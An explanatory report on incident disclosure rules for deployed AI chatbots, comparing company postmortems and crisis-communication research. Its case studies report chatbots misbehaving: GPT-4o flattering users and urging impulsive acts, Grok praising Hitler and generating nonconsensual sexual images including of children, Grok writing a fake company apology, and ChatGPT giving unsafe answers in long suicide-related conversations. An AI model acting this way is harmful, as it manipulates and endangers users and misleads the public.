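# Incident disclosure rules for deployed AI chatbots

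## What a chatbot incident is and who can be told about it

An incident disclosure rule for AI chatbots requires a company to report certain failures of its chatbot to someone outside the company, such as a government agency, the people affected or the public. A chatbot is a program, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, that answers questions in ordinary language using a large language model (software trained on large amounts of text to generate text). Aviation, medicine and nuclear power have long had reporting rules, but the rules for chatbots are new and narrow, so for most failures the company decides what to disclose, to whom and when.

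Drafters of an incident disclosure rule for chatbots can copy much of it from other industries, but chatbots differ from cars and toasters in ways that affect what a report can contain and who can write it.

### How a chatbot differs from a product on a shelf

A carmaker sells many separate cars, but a chatbot company answers all its users' questions with one model or a handful. When the company changes a model, the product changes for everyone using it at the same time.

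In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the rollout ran from Thursday to Friday. By Sunday staff could see something was wrong, and late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a company places before every conversation. On Monday they began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million users at the time, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be fairly subtle.

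A chatbot fault can reach every user within a day or two and be gone within the week. The quick removal is good for safety but makes investigation harder, because users have no old copies for investigators to examine. Investigators can't rely on a system's name to identify the version either. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, warn researchers against assuming that a system named in 2022 is technically identical to one with the same name in 2026.

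Even an unchanged chatbot can answer the same question differently from one minute to the next. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (2026) tested 14 commercial AI services with 70 prompts about blood glucose meters, sending each prompt five times a day on two days. The wording was identical every time, and the researchers requested the least random settings wherever a service accepted them. Within a single day, ten of the 14 services changed their verdict on at least one of the 70 prompts. Most answers do stay consistent. In *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026), which ran each of 270 questions ten times, GPT 5.5 was consistent on 97.0% of the questions and Claude 4.7 on 92.2%. But the inconsistent answers can directly contradict each other. Asked whether HTTPS (the padlock in the browser) makes a site safe, Claude 4.7 said in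 one run that HTTPS guarantees both encryption and a validated domain, and in another that it guarantees only encryption. So if a user reports a dangerous answer, asking the chatbot again and getting a sensible one does very little to show that the report was wrong.

That leaves the logs, the stored record of what the chatbot wrote. A user can usually reread her own conversations, but only the company can search everyone's to find out how many people the same thing happened to.

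Outsiders have tried to get around this by testing the models themselves, with mixed success. In *Challenges of Auditing*, Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026) put 50 patients' questions to the same GPT versions through ChatGPT and through the API, the programming interface that researchers and other companies use. With GPT-5.3, answers averaged 377 words in ChatGPT and 268 through the API, and invited the user to continue in 98% of ChatGPT runs and 71% of API runs. The medical content differed much less. However, the test accounts had no memory, earlier conversations or attached medical records, all of which real users have. Pu and colleagues conclude that independent testers risk measuring a different product from the one patients use.

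The other way to get the logs is through the courts. Fortune (2025) reported that the estate of Suzanne Adams, a Connecticut woman whose son killed her, alleges in a lawsuit that OpenAI declined to hand over the son's full chat history. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* describes how OpenAI resisted an order to produce ChatGPT conversation logs in a copyright case and compared the demand to making Google surrender millions of irrelevant Gmail messages. The comparison has some force because the logs that would show a failure also contain a great deal of other people's private information.

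Whoever holds the logs may also fail to notice what is in them. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of failures in generative AI cloud services that found people, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

The contrast with sold goods has limits. The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024) treats software, including AI systems, as a product whether it runs on the buyer's device or a remote server. The directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and a substantial later update can bring an older product within its scope (Product Law Perspective, 2026). Chatbots change so often that the provision on updates may matter more for them than the start date. But the directive is about who pays for damage, and a company can be fully liable for a failure that nobody outside it has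 heard of.

### Developer and operator

The developer is the company that trains the model, and the operator is the company that offers the chatbot to users. OpenAI is both for ChatGPT, but often they are two companies. Modi (2026) describes an earlier test in which researchers asked Claude 2 for health disinformation through the chatbot app Poe. Anthropic had trained Claude 2, and Quora owns Poe.

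Claude 2 refused every request. If it had complied and a reader of the result had come to harm, the complaint would probably have gone to Quora, whose name was on the app, though only Anthropic could have retrained the model. It also wouldn't have been obvious who was at fault, because an operator can add its own instructions and features, and the ChatGPT comparison above suggests how much these can change the answers. Sidhu and colleagues note that no single company sees every sign of harm. A rule that names only the developer, or only the operator, will therefore miss some relevant information.

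(The AI Incident Database has a broader word, "deployer". It takes in anyone who puts a system to use, including a law firm that files a brief full of invented citations, or a scammer.)

### Two definitions of an incident

Two definitions come up again and again. For the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, define an AI incident as an "event, circumstance or series of events" in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm. The harm can be any of these:

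- injury or damage to health, mental health included
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

If the harm has not happened but plausibly could, the OECD's term is "AI hazard", and near misses belong there.

The AI Incident Database, a public collection that its editors compile from news stories, court filings and similar sources, defines an incident more briefly, as an "alleged harm or near harm event" in which an AI system is implicated. An allegation is therefore enough, but Atherton and McGregor count a near miss only if something outside the system interrupted the chain of events. A bank clerk stopping a customer from wiring money to a scammer with a cloned voice is an example of near harm. A robot that detects its own erratic movement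 and shuts down usually doesn't qualify, because the safeguard is part of the system and worked as intended. By the same logic, a dangerous reply caught by a chatbot's own safety filter would not count.

Incident databases differ in whether they separate incidents from hazards. According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), as of April 2026 the OECD's monitor listed 9,218 incidents separately from 5,312 hazards, while the AI Incident Database had a single list of 1,460. The two gather their material differently, so the totals can't be used to compare their definitions. Statutes also differ in how they treat near misses.

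There is a decent case for counting only realised harm as an incident, and for counting near misses too. Realised harm is easier to prove, and limiting reports to it keeps their number down. Near misses offer the same lesson without a victim. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) points out that this is why the international rules for civil aviation require investigators to look into them without assigning blame. Using one word for both without saying so does not work, so from here on, "incident" means an event or pattern in which a deployed chatbot contributed to harm, and "near miss" means an event that could have caused harm but did not.

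### Three invented cases

A chatbot wrongly tells a woman that she can take ibuprofen with her blood thinner, which could cause a serious bleed. She doesn't trust the answer and doesn't take the ibuprofen. Under the OECD's definition, this is a hazard but not an incident, because nobody was harmed. The AI Incident Database usually classifies an incorrect answer that nobody relies on as an "issue" (its term for a risk that has not yet produced an event) or an ordinary product error. If she had believed the chatbot and gone to buy the pills, but the pharmacist had stopped her, the database's editors could record near harm. The company's log would be the same in both cases because it ends with the conversation, so the company may never learn what she did next, even if its duty to report depends on it.

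Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* describes a study in which a volunteer told GPT-4o about a "terrible headache." GPT-4o suggested that it might be a migraine and that resting in a dark room would help. That advice might have been fatal for a real patient with the condition in question.

If a man's conversation with a chatbot about his drinking appears in a stranger's account, the breach of his privacy rights is probably enough harm to meet the OECD's definition, even if he loses no money and keeps his job. The case is likely to qualify for the AI Incident Database if the model repeated his words to the stranger. It falls outside the database's scope if an ordinary fault in the website's access controls showed the stranger the wrong page, because the AI played no part in the exposure. A rule meant to protect the man shouldn't depend on this difference, since he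 would hardly care about it.

An update could make a chatbot praise whatever its users propose. Over the next month, some of them might quit their jobs and some might stop listening to their families, and nobody could tell which of them would have done so anyway. The OECD's definition could cover this case because it includes a "series of events", and Perset and Aranda add that small incidents may accumulate into a serious one. Someone would still have to show the harm. The case fits the AI Incident Database less easily. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) calls its own definition "eventy", and under the database's current guide a purely statistical pattern stays an issue until someone finds identifiable events inside it. Sidhu and colleagues list how to count harm that one model spreads thinly over many people as an unsolved problem. The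 harm in this example at least began with a dated update, but some low-level harms, here called standing conditions, have no clear beginning or end.

### Four audiences and four purposes

A company with an incident to report could tell a regulator, which may have the power to demand logs, order changes and impose fines, and which can keep the report confidential. It could tell the affected users, who can then see a doctor or change a password. It could tell the general public, which includes future users. Or it could send a record to a shared database, where other companies and researchers can compare it with similar cases.

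Disclosing an incident warns people, so that they can protect themselves while the danger lasts. It also helps the company and its competitors avoid repeating the failure, and makes it possible to hold someone accountable. Another reason is redress for those who were harmed, which in Atherton and McGregor's examples can mean a refund, compensation, medical support or an apology.

A disclosure can do very well on one of these counts and badly on another, as OpenAI's account of the flattering GPT-4o update did. Simon Willison (2025), a software developer, had called the company's first statement "relatively thin", but he compared the longer second one to a good postmortem of a service outage. It deserved that praise as a source of lessons. OpenAI explained that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably helped make the model flattering, that some expert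 testers had felt something was off, and that the company launched the update anyway because its test users liked it. The statement came too late to serve as a warning, because OpenAI published it on 2 May, after withdrawing the update. It provided only partial accountability, since OpenAI conceded that the launch was "the wrong call" but was judging itself. It also didn't help users who had made bad decisions on the chatbot's encouragement while the update was live, or give them a way to find out which of their conversations to distrust.

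A confidential report to a regulator may lead to a fine or an order, but it warns others only if the regulator passes it on. A private message to a user whose conversation leaked helps that user, but other companies learn nothing from it.

Some of these purposes also conflict. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) examined reporting in nine safety-critical industries and found that few systems pursue both learning and accountability. This is because people tend not to volunteer information that they expect will get them fined. Wei and Heim suggest that a government that wants both may need separate systems, such as a voluntary channel for sharing lessons and another through which citizens' complaints can lead to an audit.

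### The decisions a rule has to make

Whoever writes a disclosure rule for chatbots has to settle the following, roughly in this order, since each answer limits the next:

1. Which failures trigger a report? This includes whether near misses count, how severe the harm must be, and what to do about harm that is slight for each user but spread over millions.
2. Who must report, the developer, the operator or both? To which authority, and within how many hours or days?
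3. What must the company tell the affected users, what must it tell the public, and what may it keep confidential?
4. Where do the reports end up, who can read them, and who checks them against the company's logs?

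## What AI companies disclosed after public chatbot failures

Most of what the public knows about why chatbots fail comes from the companies that run them, in blog posts, status notices and social media statements. Companies published most of these voluntarily, so they give a fair idea of which facts companies will disclose on their own and which a rule would have to require. Software engineers have long written similar accounts for one another, called postmortems, and their conventions are a reasonable standard for judging the companies' disclosures.

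### What a full postmortem contains

*Postmortem Action Items* (Lunney, Lueder and Beyer, 2017) defines a postmortem as a written record of an incident's impact, the steps engineers took to limit or end it, its root causes, and the follow-up work meant to prevent a repeat. Engineers normally quantify the impact. In a sample postmortem from Google, shown in a talk at the engineering conference Conf42 (2022), an imaginary search engine for Shakespeare goes down for 66 minutes, and the engineers estimate that 1.21 billion queries were lost.

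Google's engineers decide in advance which failures need a postmortem. Google's *Postmortem Culture* lists common triggers, including a visible drop in quality beyond a set threshold, any loss of data, and an engineer having to reverse a release. Another is a monitoring failure, which usually means a person found the problem before any alarm did. Nearly all the chatbot failures described below called for a postmortem under that last trigger.

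A postmortem should also be blameless, meaning it identifies causes without accusing a person or team. Wei and Heim found that people hold back information that could get them fined, and people may do the same when they expect to be blamed.

These conventions developed inside companies, where a sceptical colleague can check the timeline against the logs, but readers of a postmortem on a company's blog can't.

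### Three early cases

In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, internally codenamed Sydney, threatened some testers and told a New York Times reporter that it loved him. Eight days after launch, Microsoft said that conversations of 15 or more questions could confuse the model, and two days later it capped conversations at five turns. Microsoft did not say how many people had seen such replies.

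OpenAI gave a more exact account the following month, after a bug in an open-source library showed some ChatGPT users the titles of strangers' conversations. It took the service offline on 20 March and published its account on 24 March. OpenAI named the library and said the bug might also have exposed payment details belonging to 1.2% of the paying subscribers who were active during a nine-hour window. Users had spotted the conversation titles, but OpenAI found the payment problem itself and contacted the people affected. Exact disclosure was easier because this was an ordinary software fault and OpenAI could count the people affected.

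In February 2024, Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people after the chatbot depicted Nazi-era German soldiers as people of various races. A day later, Google explained that it had tuned the model to show a range of people but had not accounted for requests where a range was clearly wrong.

### OpenAI's two accounts of the flattering update

Users complained about GPT-4o's flattery before OpenAI commented on it. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, acknowledged on X on 27 April 2025 that recent updates had made the model's personality annoying. OpenAI published its first post about the problem on 29 April, five days after the rollout began, and a much longer one on 2 May.

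In its April post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had withdrawn the update. Much of the post describes planned features, such as a choice of personalities. It gave no timeline of the incident and did not explain how the update had passed the company's checks, so another developer could have learned very little from it.

In its May post, OpenAI explained that it had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone but together may have made the model flatter users. OpenAI believed that the changes had jointly weakened the main reward signal, a score used in training to make good answers more likely, which had kept flattery in check. OpenAI also admitted that none of its pre-launch tests measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. The safety tests that could stop a launch mostly looked for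 harm by malicious users.

OpenAI promised to let behaviour problems block a launch even when the only evidence is a tester's impression. It also said it would announce subtle updates as well as large ones and list their known limitations.

OpenAI's May post includes everything the engineers' standard requires except the impact. OpenAI never estimated how many conversations the update distorted, though it could have done so from a sample of its logs. It also didn't describe what happened to anyone who took the chatbot's encouragement seriously.

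Three more days of investigation probably explain much of the difference between the two posts, and public criticism may explain some of the rest. Several journalists who wanted to write about the flattery had already contacted Willison (2025) when the April post appeared.

### xAI's explanations for Grok

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly to posts on X, the social network Musk also owns. Outsiders can therefore read, quote and count many of its answers without asking for logs.

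On 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. Two days later, xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" made to Grok's system prompt early on 14 May. The Decoder (2025) noted that xAI had given the same reason for an incident in February. The company promised to publish its system prompts on GitHub, where, according to IT-Online, it invited the public to comment on every change. It also promised constant monitoring and further checks on prompt changes.

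xAI did not name the person who changed the prompt, and a blameless postmortem wouldn't have done so either. But it would have explained how one person could alter what Grok told the public without anyone else's approval, particularly if something similar had happened three months before.

xAI's account of its next failure was much better. On 8 July Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", in some cases without any provocation from users. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length from the statement xAI issued late on Friday 11 July. At about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July, xAI had updated some code that fed into Grok, and the update brought back a set of discarded instructions. The faulty version ran for 16 hours. By experimenting with the instructions, xAI traced the behaviour to a few lines, which it published. One told Grok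 that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", and another told it to reply like a human and keep things engaging. xAI said these had led Grok to echo whatever extremism was already in a thread. It removed the old code and published the new prompt.

xAI's statement quoted the exact words that caused the failure, which few other companies have done. It also corrected the chief executive, Elon Musk, who had said on 9 July that Grok was "too compliant to user prompts". His explanation put much of the responsibility on users, but xAI's investigation traced the failure to the company's instructions. If a disclosure rule had accepted his first remark as the incident report, that report would have given a misleading cause.

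In the quoted passages, xAI did not say how many offensive replies there were, why no test had caught the old instructions before they went live, or why the fault lasted 16 hours despite the monitoring it had promised in May.

Six months later, X and xAI disclosed far less about a much worse failure. Harrison Dupré (2026) gives the timeline in *Is Grok Still Being Used to Create Nonconsensual Sexual Images*. On 24 December 2025, Musk announced a feature that let X users edit pictures with Grok, including other people's pictures without those people's consent. In late December, large numbers of users began asking Grok to undress women and girls, and Grok posted the results publicly. Musk first responded on 2 January, with a laughing emoji.

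Some news outlets reported an apology that nobody at xAI had written. Grok had generated it at a user's request, as Belanger (2026) pointed out in *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids*. A chatbot can produce a convincing statement of regret, with promises of better safeguards, even when nobody at the company has made the decisions it describes.

In its first official statement, on 3 January, X said that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. Belanger (2026), in *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (CSAM is child sexual abuse material), noted that X offered no apology for how Grok worked. X's position has some merit, since users did type the requests, but X and xAI had built the feature, chosen what it would refuse and connected it to a public feed, none of which users controlled.

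X introduced its fixes piecemeal. On 9 January it limited Grok's image editing to paying users, who could still use it to undress people in images. On 14 January, according to DW, X said it had stopped the Grok account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, including for paying users. The next day, reporters found that Grok's separate app and website still produced nude images of real people.

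Outsiders had to supply figures on Grok's sexualised images. The researcher Genevieve Oh examined a day's output from the Grok account and found about 6,700 sexually suggestive or undressed images an hour, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made roughly 23,000 sexualised images of children in 11 days, as reported in Deepfake Watch's *Blame the User, Not the Bot*. These estimates depend on what outsiders could see and what they judged to be sexualised, and xAI could have used its records to correct them.

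X's January statements also did not give a cause. Its earlier risk assessments discussed generative AI as a source of illegal content, but AI Forensics' *Grok Unleashed* (2026) found that they did not name Grok. India's IT ministry gave X 72 hours to report what it had done. Ofcom (2026), the UK's online safety regulator, opened a formal investigation on 12 January and was still trying to find out "what went wrong" three days later. Consistent with its first statement, xAI sued one of its users in July 2026 over abuse images made with Grok.

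### Anthropic's accounts of degraded answers

Anthropic has published some of the most technical accounts, about failures that were mostly a nuisance. In August and early September 2025 its Claude models gave some users noticeably worse answers than usual. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), Anthropic traced the trouble to these faults:

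- A routing error, at its worst on 31 August, affected 16% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model in a single hour.
- A misconfiguration of some servers corrupted the output of several models between 25 August and 2 September.
- A hidden bug in a compiler, the software that translates a program for a particular chip, affected the Haiku 3.5 model for almost two weeks.

The 16% figure is unusual because hardly any other company in these cases measured a failure at all. How large a failure looks also depends on what the company counts. A commenter on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, pointed out that, according to Anthropic's postmortem, about 30% of people using Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Their follow-up messages were then likely to go to the same server. A fault like this can look small when measured by requests, even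 though nearly a third of a product's users have run into it.

Anthropic's disclosures were precise but slow. The routing error began on 5 August. At the end of the month, Anthropic posted a notice about one episode, a drop in the quality of Opus 4.1 between 25 and 28 August. IsDown's *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* (2025) preserves that notice. The Decoder (2025) reported that users had been complaining for weeks before Anthropic confirmed a wider problem. Anthropic acknowledged two bugs on 9 September, 35 days after the first began, in *Model output quality* (2025), a running notice on its status page. It added another affected model on 12 September and published the full postmortem on 17 September.

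Part of the delay came from limited access to users' conversations, which also hampers outside investigators. Anthropic explained in its postmortem, quoted in Willison (2025), that its privacy controls limit when engineers may read these conversations, especially those that users haven't sent in as feedback. Its automated tests had missed the decline, in part because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. A disclosure rule with a short deadline would need to allow for these privacy limits, or it would give companies a reason to read more private conversations.

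Publishing the details let outsiders criticise the repair. In a comment quoted by InfoQ, Mike Hearn was struck by the apparent absence of unit tests, small automatic checks on individual pieces of code. Anthropic's plan relied on more numerous and more sensitive evaluations of the model's answers.

Seven months later, in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April 2026, Anthropic traced another round of complaints to three changes to its programming tool and related products. On 4 March it had reduced how long Claude thought by default, because some users found the tool so slow that it seemed frozen. On 26 March it introduced a bug that made Claude keep discarding its earlier reasoning in any session that had been idle for over an hour. On 16 April it told Claude to write less, which made its code worse. By 20 April it had reversed or fixed all three.

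Anthropic called the change of 4 March "the wrong tradeoff". It also admitted that the reasoning bug had got past human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. At first, neither its staff's own use of the product nor its evaluations had reproduced the complaints. Anthropic promised to have more employees use the same version as customers. It also reported that its newest model, Opus 4.7, found the bug when asked to review the code, while the older Opus 4.6 did not, a useful technical finding that is also good publicity for Opus 4.7. Anthropic reset usage limits for all subscribers, a small form of redress that OpenAI and xAI did not offer in the posts discussed above.

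When Fortune (2026) covered the complaints, Anthropic rejected any suggestion that it had not been open and said that it had documented the causes "in full". That is a fair description of what it disclosed about the causes, but it did not say how many users or sessions any of the changes had affected. The closest figure it gave was a 3% drop on one evaluation after the instruction to write less.

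### OpenAI after the death of Adam Raine

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI on 26 August. They allege that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times in those conversations, six times as often as Adam did, according to the news report *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people when they need it most"*.

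The same day, OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), which referred to "recent heartbreaking cases" without naming Raine or describing what had happened to him. OpenAI admitted that its safeguards worked better in short exchanges and that over a long conversation "parts of the model's safety training may degrade", so ChatGPT might refer a user to a crisis line early on but give an unsafe answer many messages later. It also said that its filters sometimes failed to block content because they rated it as less serious than it was. It announced parental controls and said it was considering ways to connect users with trusted contacts. The following week, OpenAI added that it would soon send some conversations showing acute distress to a model that reasons for longer.

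Parents and other chatbot companies could act on the warning about long conversations in OpenAI's post, but the post lacks most of what a postmortem should include. OpenAI gave no timeline, model version or number of unsafe replies. It wrote that it had "learned over time" that the safeguards weaken, but didn't say when it had learned this. The date could matter a great deal in deciding whether OpenAI should have warned people sooner. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI had admitted that GPT-4o sometimes failed to notice when a user seemed delusional or emotionally dependent on it, and called such failures rare without saying how rare.

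Some of this silence is reasonable. The conversations were the private messages of Adam Raine, a boy who had died, and lawyers usually advise companies against discussing a newly filed case. But OpenAI could have published the date and the failure rate without quoting his messages.

On 27 October it published some numbers. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) the company estimated that, in a given week:

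- 0.07% of active users show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania.
- 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent.
- 0.15% show signs of potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

OpenAI gave only percentages. The Decoder applied them to roughly 800 million weekly users and got about 560,000 people in the first group and 1.2 million in each of the others. The groups overlap, so adding the totals would count some people more than once. OpenAI also warned that such conversations are hard to detect and that its estimates might change considerably.

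*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) misreports OpenAI's figures. It gives 0.07%, or around 500,000 people, as the share with risk factors for "psychosis, mania, or suicidal ideation", but OpenAI's rate for possible suicidal planning or intent alone is more than twice that. Anyone who used the merged figure to set a reporting threshold would start from a number that is far too low.

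The larger problem is that these rates measure distress among users, which is common in any large population, rather than how often ChatGPT answered badly. OpenAI said that answers falling short of its standards had become 65% to 80% less frequent, depending on the subject, but it did not publish the starting rate. Without that rate, readers can't tell whether a 65% reduction leaves a handful of bad answers a week or many thousands.

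OpenAI did publish absolute scores from its own tests, but it had made the tests deliberately difficult, so the scores aren't rates for ordinary use. On more than 1,000 hard conversations about mental health, the new version of GPT-5 met OpenAI's standards 92% of the time, compared with 27% for the previous version. On hard conversations about self-harm and suicide, the scores were 91% and 77%. In its August post, OpenAI had presented GPT-5 as a meaningful improvement on GPT-4o in mental health emergencies. Readers of that post could not have known that the model would score 27% on a test OpenAI published two months later.

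Even the grading involves some judgement. Clinicians who rated the answers agreed with one another between 71% and 77% of the time.

OpenAI has continued to publish on the subject as the lawsuits have multiplied. A California court has combined several of them into one proceeding, and OpenAI expected the plaintiffs' lawyers to file more. In May 2026 OpenAI described changes to help ChatGPT recognise danger that becomes clear only over many messages. Its evidence again came from internal testing.

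The August post also said that OpenAI might tell the police if reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others, a rule that drew little notice at the time. In February 2026 a shooter killed several people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the shooter's account in June 2025 over violent content but had not alerted the police. The public learned of the ban from The Wall Street Journal after the shooting. OpenAI then explained that its staff had considered a referral but decided that the account did not meet the threshold, which the company alone had set.

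### For and against leaving it to the companies

The best argument for voluntary postmortems is that some have been very good. xAI published the offending instructions within four days of the faulty update, and OpenAI published a detailed account of its training mistake within eight. A government form probably would not have drawn out OpenAI's admission that it overruled expert testers who had doubts. Engineers write more freely when they choose what to explain, and they can explain faults that no official thought to ask about.

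Competitors read these accounts too. InfoQ quotes an OpenAI employee who congratulated Anthropic's engineers on their 2025 postmortem, and a Google DeepMind employee who wondered whether running Claude on three kinds of hardware was worth the trouble. Neither employee could have responded to a confidential filing. A badly designed reporting requirement could even make the public accounts less informative, if companies' lawyers insisted that blog posts contain nothing beyond the official form.

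Companies choose which failures to write about, and in practice they choose ones the public has already noticed. In every main case here, users, reporters or a bereaved family made the problem public before the company wrote about it. OpenAI's October figures are a partial exception because nobody outside the company could have produced them, though it published them two months after the Raine lawsuit. People are much less likely to notice a slightly wrong drug dose than a chatbot that flatters them or praises Hitler, and a company that finds such dosing errors in its own logs has little reason to write about them.

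Companies also tend to give less detail when the harm is worse. Anthropic published long technical accounts of poor answers and bad code, while OpenAI's post on the day of the Raine lawsuit gave no account of the case, and X's statements about the abuse images gave no cause for the failure. These are only a handful of cases, and xAI's July statement is an exception. An infrastructure bug is also easier to explain than a death. But a company facing a lawsuit or an investigation has a reason to say little, and the public most needs an explanation in those cases.

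Nobody independent confirmed the causes given in these posts, the share of requests affected, or the claim that a fix worked. The companies' promises are no easier to verify. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026), which classified thousands of reported responses to AI incidents, cautions that an announced measure may never have been carried out. Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations in September 2025, but its evaluations missed the Claude Code problems the following spring. Those faults were of a different kind, so Anthropic may well have kept its promise, but customers have no way to check whether it did.

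On balance, the companies have earned some trust to explain the technical causes of failures, but much less to judge how many people a failure affected. A disclosure rule could leave the technical explanation mostly to them and require what they keep leaving out, especially the number of people affected and the date the company first knew about the failure.

The table compares the main cases. It counts days from the start of the fault unless it states otherwise.

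| Failure | Who raised it | First company statement | Cause given | People affected | Changes announced | Main omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's flattery, April 2025 | Users | 3 days (Altman); 5 days (company post) | Training changes that together favoured flattery | No figure | Update withdrawn; behaviour can block a launch | Conversations affected; effects on users |
| Grok on South Africa, May 2025 | Users | 2 days | Unauthorised prompt change | No figure | Prompts published; more checks | How the change got past review |
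| Grok's praise of Hitler, July 2025 | Users | 2 days (Musk); 4 days (xAI) | Discarded instructions restored by an update | No figure; fault ran 16 hours | Old code removed; new prompt published | Number of replies; why tests missed it |
| Grok's sexualised images, from December 2025 | Users and press | About 6 days after the trend took off | None; X blamed users | No company figure; about 6,700 images an hour by an outside count | Limited to paying users, then partly blocked | Cause; scale |
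| Claude's degraded answers, August 2025 | Users | 35 days (earlier notice for one episode) | Three infrastructure bugs | 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour; about 30% of Claude Code users | More sensitive evaluations; better debugging tools | Unit tests, according to one critic |
| Claude Code's decline, March 2026 | Users | 50 days (postmortem) | Three product changes | No figure | Changes reversed; usage limits reset | Users and sessions affected |
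| ChatGPT and Adam Raine, 2025 | His parents | Day of the lawsuit, over four months after his death | Safeguards weaken in long conversations | No figure for unsafe replies; later, rates of distress | Parental controls; some conversations rerouted | The case itself; when OpenAI knew; rate of unsafe replies |

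## Whether it pays a company to admit a failure first

The companies in the main cases above spoke only once a failure was public, and they might have done better by speaking first. Crisis communication researchers, who study how organisations respond to bad news about themselves, have tested this repeatedly. Disclosing a failure first, which they call "stealing thunder", usually helps a little when the news would have come out anyway. But a company that finds a failure in its own logs rarely knows whether anyone else will find it, and if the chance is small, staying silent usually harms the company less.

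### How blame damages a reputation

Much of this research builds on situational crisis communication theory, which the communication scholar Timothy Coombs developed. According to the theory, people look for someone to blame when something bad and unexpected happens, and a company's reputation suffers more the more they blame it. Coombs sorts crises into three groups by how much blame they usually attract:

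- In a victim crisis, such as a natural disaster, product tampering or a false rumour, people hardly blame the company.
- In an accidental crisis, such as a technical fault that makes a product harmful, they blame it a little.
- In an intentional crisis, they blame it heavily. This group includes deliberate misconduct but also, despite its name, harm that results from human error.

A crisis does more damage if the company has had a similar one before or has a record of treating people badly. An accident can then do as much damage as an intentional crisis.

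The company should first tell people how to protect themselves, then choose a response that matches how much it is to blame. It can deny a false rumour. After an accident, it can offer an excuse or argue that the damage is limited. After an intentional crisis, or an accident that follows earlier ones, it should apologise or compensate people. Coombs advises against apologising more than the blame requires, because a full apology is expensive and can make people suspect that the problem is worse than they thought.

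Chatbot failures don't fit neatly into these groups. In *Empathic Mirroring Responses to Compensate for AI Chatbot Failures*, Jimenez Barreto, Kapuscinski and colleagues (2025) showed 58 American consumers a news report about a service company's faulty chatbot. The report named the company, the chatbot, its developer and the customers as possibly at fault, and the participants did not agree on who was to blame.

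A company can therefore partly influence how people classify a crisis, and under the theory, it has a reason to leave out facts that other developers need. OpenAI's admission that it launched the flattering GPT-4o update despite expert testers' doubts was one of the most useful parts of its account, but it also made the failure look less like a technical fault and more like human error, which attracts more blame.

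The theory predicts damage to a company's reputation better than it predicts which responses will repair it. Ma and Zhan (2016), in *Effects of attributed responsibility and response strategies on organizational reputation*, pooled 35 investigations from 24 studies. Reputation had a strong correlation of -0.54 with how much people blamed the company, but only 0.23 with a well-matched response (a correlation runs from -1 to 1, and 0 means no link). Squaring these figures shows that blame could account for about 29% of the variation in reputation and the response for about 5%.

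Both results also varied with the crisis story participants read, so neither figure will hold for every kind of failure. Coombs replied in *Reflections on a meta-analysis* that every theory has limits and that the pooled results help show where this one works and where other approaches would do better.

The theory is about what a company says. Alriyami (2020) points out in *Steal Thunder or Be Trumped Up* that it does not cover whether the company says it first.

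### Experiments on speaking first

The idea of stealing thunder comes from the courtroom. In experiments from the 1990s, mock jurors trusted a defendant more, and were less likely to convict, when the defence revealed damaging evidence before the prosecution did. In one of the early tests with organisations, Arpan and Roskos-Ewoldsen (2005) found that people rated an organisation as more credible when it was the first to report its own bad news.

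Fennis and Stroebe (2013), in *Softening the blow*, report three experiments with students at Dutch universities. In the first, 65 students read that an invented drug company's cholesterol pill could cause headaches. Some read that the company had announced this itself, and the others that an outside agency had discovered it. The researchers then offered everyone a free CD-ROM with a health check made by the same company. Of the 34 students who had read about the company's own announcement, 20 ordered the CD-ROM (59%), compared with four of the other 31 (13%). The difference is very large, but it rests on only 24 orders. This is one of the few results in the field that measure what people did, not just what they said they thought.

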